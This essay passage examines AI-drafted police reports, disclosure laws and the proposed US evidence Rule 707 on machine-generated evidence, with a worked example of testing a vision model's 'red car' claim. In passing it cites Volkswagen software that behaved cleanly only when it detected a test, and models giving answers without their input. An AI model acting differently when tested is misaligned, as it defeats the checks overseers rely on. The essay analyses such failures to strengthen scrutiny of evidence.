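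Many places have no such rules. SmarterArticles reports that Wyoming doesn't require police to disclose AI use or keep the original draft, although police in three of its cities were testing AI tools in 2026. Some agencies have set stricter limits than any disclosure law. San Diego's police department banned the use of AI to draft reports, effective 23 March 2026, according to Vista Criminal Law.

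### Vendors, prosecutors and civil-liberties groups

Axon argues that a human officer must edit and approve every report and remains fully responsible for it. When EFF investigated in 2025, Draft One didn't save its drafts, and the text disappeared when the officer closed the window. Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* recounts that Axon defended this by comparing it to the way police have always worked, with departments keeping only the final report. The comparison is weak because an officer's own rough draft records the officer's earlier thinking, whereas an AI draft comes from another source and may have influenced that thinking.

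Prosecutors have a practical reason to be cautious because they have to defend the reports in court. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, decided in 2024 not to accept AI-drafted narratives. Its chief deputy wrote of "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now", as quoted in Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers*. Gay Woodhouse, a former attorney general of Wyoming, told a local newspaper that it would be awful to lose a case over undisclosed AI use.

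EFF's main objection is that outsiders can't audit the tool. California's public defenders supported SB 524 because police narratives too often "become the default truth". The ACLU wants officers to stop using AI for reports, and thinks better technology can't fix AI's effect on their memory, even in theory.

That seems right about software that shows officers a draft first, but departments could change the order. The officer at the traffic stop could spend two minutes describing aloud what she saw, with the camera still running, before she reads anything. If she says "he put his hand in the glove box", the model can base "I observed" on her own account of what she saw. If she says only that he moved his hand, a defence lawyer can compare that with the signed report. Neither state's disclosure rules require this step, and it would take some of the time the software is supposed to save.

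## The proposed US court rule on machine evidence

A defence lawyer can cross-examine the officer who signed an AI-drafted report. But if a party submits a machine's output as evidence without such a witness, there may be nobody to question.

Witnesses in American courts swear to tell the truth and answer the other side's questions. If the witness is an expert, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also requires the judge to find the expert's method reliable before the jury hears the opinion. A machine can't take an oath, and Rule 702 clearly applies only when an expert testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, is concerned about evidence that is subject to neither check. For example, a police officer might present a facial recognition match after pressing a button, without knowing how the program works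 or how often it is wrong.

The party offering the output must still authenticate it by showing that it is what they claim. The standard is low. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman had put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to herself and traced it to the home of a man accused of embezzling mail. She couldn't explain how AirTags work, but she had successfully tested the method once by sending mail to her brother, and the appeals court accepted this as enough. The AirTag's location was probably correct, but one successful test would be weak support for a less familiar device.

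### Roth's "Machine Testimony"

The idea for a new rule came from Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley. In "Machine Testimony", a 2017 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, Roth argues that some machine output resembles human testimony because its value depends on whether its source is credible. Courts distrust hearsay partly because an absent speaker may have lied, spoken ambiguously, misremembered or misperceived. Roth describes similar "black box dangers" in machines: their output may be false by design, unclear, or based on unsound analysis.

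Volkswagen's diesel cars were false by design, because their software fully controlled emissions only when it detected a test. A program that prints "match" without showing how close the match is would be inarticulate, because jurors could read too much into the word. A program's analysis may be unsound because of its designers' assumptions, the data it learned from, or a mistake by its operator.

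Roth proposes other safeguards because an oath would not address these dangers. The opposing side should have access to the machine before trial and be able to test it on its own inputs. It should also receive information about how the machine works and the machine's prior outputs, which could reveal inconsistent answers, just as a witness's earlier statements can reveal a changed story. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case, an expert had checked a damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot but couldn't remember the prompt. When the court repeatedly entered a single prompt into Copilot, it got a different figure each time.

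### What Rule 707 would require

The committee's proposal, Rule 707, takes up mainly the question of reliability. As published for comment in August 2025, it would apply when a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert witness, and Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence if it had come from a human witness. The judge could then admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four conditions:

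1. It will help the jury or judge to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
2. It is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
4. It reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

The party offering the evidence would have to show that the evidence more likely than not meets these conditions. Judges applying Rule 702 often consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs and whether specialists in the field accept it.

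The published text exempts "simple scientific instruments". The committee's examples are a mercury thermometer, a battery-operated digital thermometer and an electronic scale. Each measures one familiar quantity, and its users can often find out when it is wrong.

The committee's explanatory note advises judges to exclude a system's result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But the party offering the result can overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate, which is the kind of evidence a reliabilist would recommend. One article in the committee's papers quotes the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust an experimental aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe or an unexplained one that has completed 100 flights. The second seems the better choice, although 100 flights is a short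 record for an aircraft.

Tests can also mislead if they resemble the training data too closely. Another article in the papers describes a system that learned to identify horses by a copyright tag found only on the horse pictures. It would have passed any test that used more pictures from the same collection.

### From publication to a pause

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules counted 59 comments on the proposal. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers was among the supporters. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

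The committee met on 7 May 2026 and chose to revise the rule and study it further. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the version that members preferred. It would cover evidence produced by "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, drop the exemption for simple instruments, and require the party offering the evidence to give the other side reasonable notice. That party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances the judge could rely on other proof. Once the judge admitted the evidence, the party could present it to the jury without an expert.

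The committee did not publish this version for comment. It planned to consult technology experts first, and Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is needed. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. As of December 2026, Rule 707 is a draft with no legal force. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, had expected that a revised rule sent out for comment in 2026 could take effect in December 2028. On the same timetable, the earliest date is now December 2029.

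### The main objections

Many critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer machine evidence without an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, argued that the text would probably encourage them to offer unreliable evidence. Roth replied that parties can already offer machine output alone, and that the rule would only add a condition. Capra compares the rule to a road sign that says "Go Back". They are right that an extra condition can't make evidence easier to admit. But some lawyers who had never thought of doing without an expert might read the published rule as instructions for doing so. The revised version reduces this risk by stating in the rule that an expert is usually needed.

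The Department of Justice argued that existing rules suffice and that there are few or no examples of their failing. It wrote that if a conclusion requires an expert, Rule 702 already applies, and if it doesn't, Rule 707 wouldn't apply either. This assumes that judges will insist on an expert whenever the subject requires one. They sometimes do something similar, as in *United States v. Gogic*, a 2025 drug-trafficking case in which the court refused to admit decrypted messages that the government had supported only with a certificate. But the court relied on the rules about authentication, and *Gafford* shows that those rules can require very little.

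Rule 403 also lets judges exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. However, several appeals courts have held that a judge must assess that value on the assumption that the jury will believe the evidence, so the rule is poorly suited to excluding unreliable evidence. The disagreement is partly about how common the problem is. Civil lawyers told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that they had never encountered it, while a federal public defender reported that prosecutors increasingly introduce machine output through officers who can't explain it.

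A third objection is that courts and opposing parties often can't examine proprietary systems. The committee has left disputes over trade secrets to the committees on civil and criminal procedure. Paul Grimm, a retired judge, and Maura Grossman, a law professor, recommend that courts usually order disclosure but restrict what the other side may do with the information. Roth suggested that judges also consider whether independent researchers can get licences to test the software. The Justice Department objected that this would count against the government's proprietary programs, but the revised note includes the suggestion. A judge could therefore count a refusal to license the software against the party offering the evidence.

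Critics also found the wording too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that a computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence". That worry is overstated, because the rule covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. This limit causes a different problem for observation reports.

### A red car on a security video

Suppose a model watches a security video and reports, "The video shows a red car." A person needs no expertise to say that a car is red, so Rule 707 would probably not apply. But a human witness would need personal knowledge of the car and would face cross-examination. Neither safeguard applies to the model's statement. The rule's test depends on what people find hard, which is a poor guide to what models get wrong. On Humanity's First Exam, whose questions people find easy, most of the models' errors were in visual perception.

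If the video is clear, the judge can have the jury watch it. Suppose instead that a burglar drove away at night under orange street lights, and the picture is so poor that judging the car's colour takes expertise. The rule would then probably apply. If the defendant owns a red car and the prosecution wants to use the model's statement, the court would need at least five things.

| Item | What it could reveal | Requirement it serves |
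|---|---|---|
| The original video | Whether the model received the right footage, and what people can make out in it | Arrival of the input, and a chance to find defeaters |
| The model version and prompt | Which system produced the statement, and whether the prompt suggested "red" | Identifying the process whose reliability matters, and truthfulness about the source |
| Error rates on comparable footage | How often "red" is wrong in such conditions | Reliability, and the positive reasons that reductionists ask for |
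| Repeated runs | Whether the answer changes | A check for a defeater |
| A run with the video withheld | Whether the model answers "red" anyway | Dependence on the input |

The prompt matters because the detective may have asked, "Is this the suspect's red Honda?" If the model still answers "red" when asked this without the video, its original answer is little evidence about the car. If it declines to answer, the court should also test it on a copy of the video in which the car is blue, to check that its answer changes with the colour.

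The error rates determine how strongly the statement supports the claim that the car is red. Suppose that on comparable night footage the model answers "red" for 90% of red cars and 5% of other cars, which gives a likelihood ratio of 18. If one car in ten in the area is red, the statement raises the probability that this one is from 10% to about 67%. In daylight the rates might be 99% and 0.5%, and the same statement would raise the probability to about 96%. A prosecutor who quoted the daylight figures for night footage would make the evidence seem much stronger than it is.

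Deciding which footage is comparable raises the generality problem, which hospitals also face with mammograms. The Justice Department expects judges to rule on whole tools, so that one ruling could affect many later cases. A ruling that a model "reads video reliably" would be too broad to settle a case about orange street lights, and the developer may have changed the model since the ruling.

Running the model repeatedly is most useful when its answers differ. If the model answers "red" 13 times and "brown" 7 times, a jury that hears only "The video shows a red car" gets a false impression. Twenty answers of "red" would add only a little support for the claim that the car is red.

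Most of these items resemble what commenters asked for. Robert Thies, a lawyer who supported the rule, wanted parties to disclose the system's version, its input and settings, any known error rates, and whether the output can be reproduced. Neither his list nor the revised note mentions running the system with the input withheld, although a vision-language model can describe a video it never received. The committee may have been thinking of programs such as facial recognition, which can't report a match without a photograph.

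The assurance view requires a person who takes responsibility for the statement, and none of the five items supplies one. An expert witness would meet this requirement only in part, since the expert can answer for how the system works but has no first-hand knowledge of the car. Lawyers for Civil Justice asks whether the other side can test such evidence at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine. Roth notes that lawyers could question many AI systems directly. But the replies would only be more testimony from the same source.

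### Disclosure outside court

Disclosure proposals outside court cover some of the same information. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups and under different conditions. A model card could include error rates for night footage, but not the detective's prompt. Under a technical standard called content credentials, a file carries a signed record of the changes made to it. This could help show that the video is the original, but not that the model described it correctly. Yang and colleagues' proposal for coding agents comes closest to covering the five items because it attaches evidence to each claim. California's police-report law similarly preserves the first draft.

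Unlike these proposals, Rule 707 would let a judge exclude the evidence if the information is missing or unfavourable, so the party that wants to use the evidence has a strong reason to provide the information. By contrast, if an app's developer publishes no error rates, the user can only decide whether to use the app anyway.

In court, the other side's lawyers also have a motive to look for faults in what a party discloses, and they usually have the time. In federal criminal cases, the court can pay for an expert if the defendant can't. But disclosure can fall short even in court. Roth told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that researchers pay a great deal for licences to test some programs, and the ACLU warned that a tool's documentation often comes from the company that sells it.

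Disclosure helps readers much less if they lack the time, skill or equipment to use it. A blind person who asks an app about a crossing light can't inspect the photograph and has no time to compare twenty repeated runs. Such users benefit mainly when sighted testers use the information for them, and they then need a reason to trust the testers.
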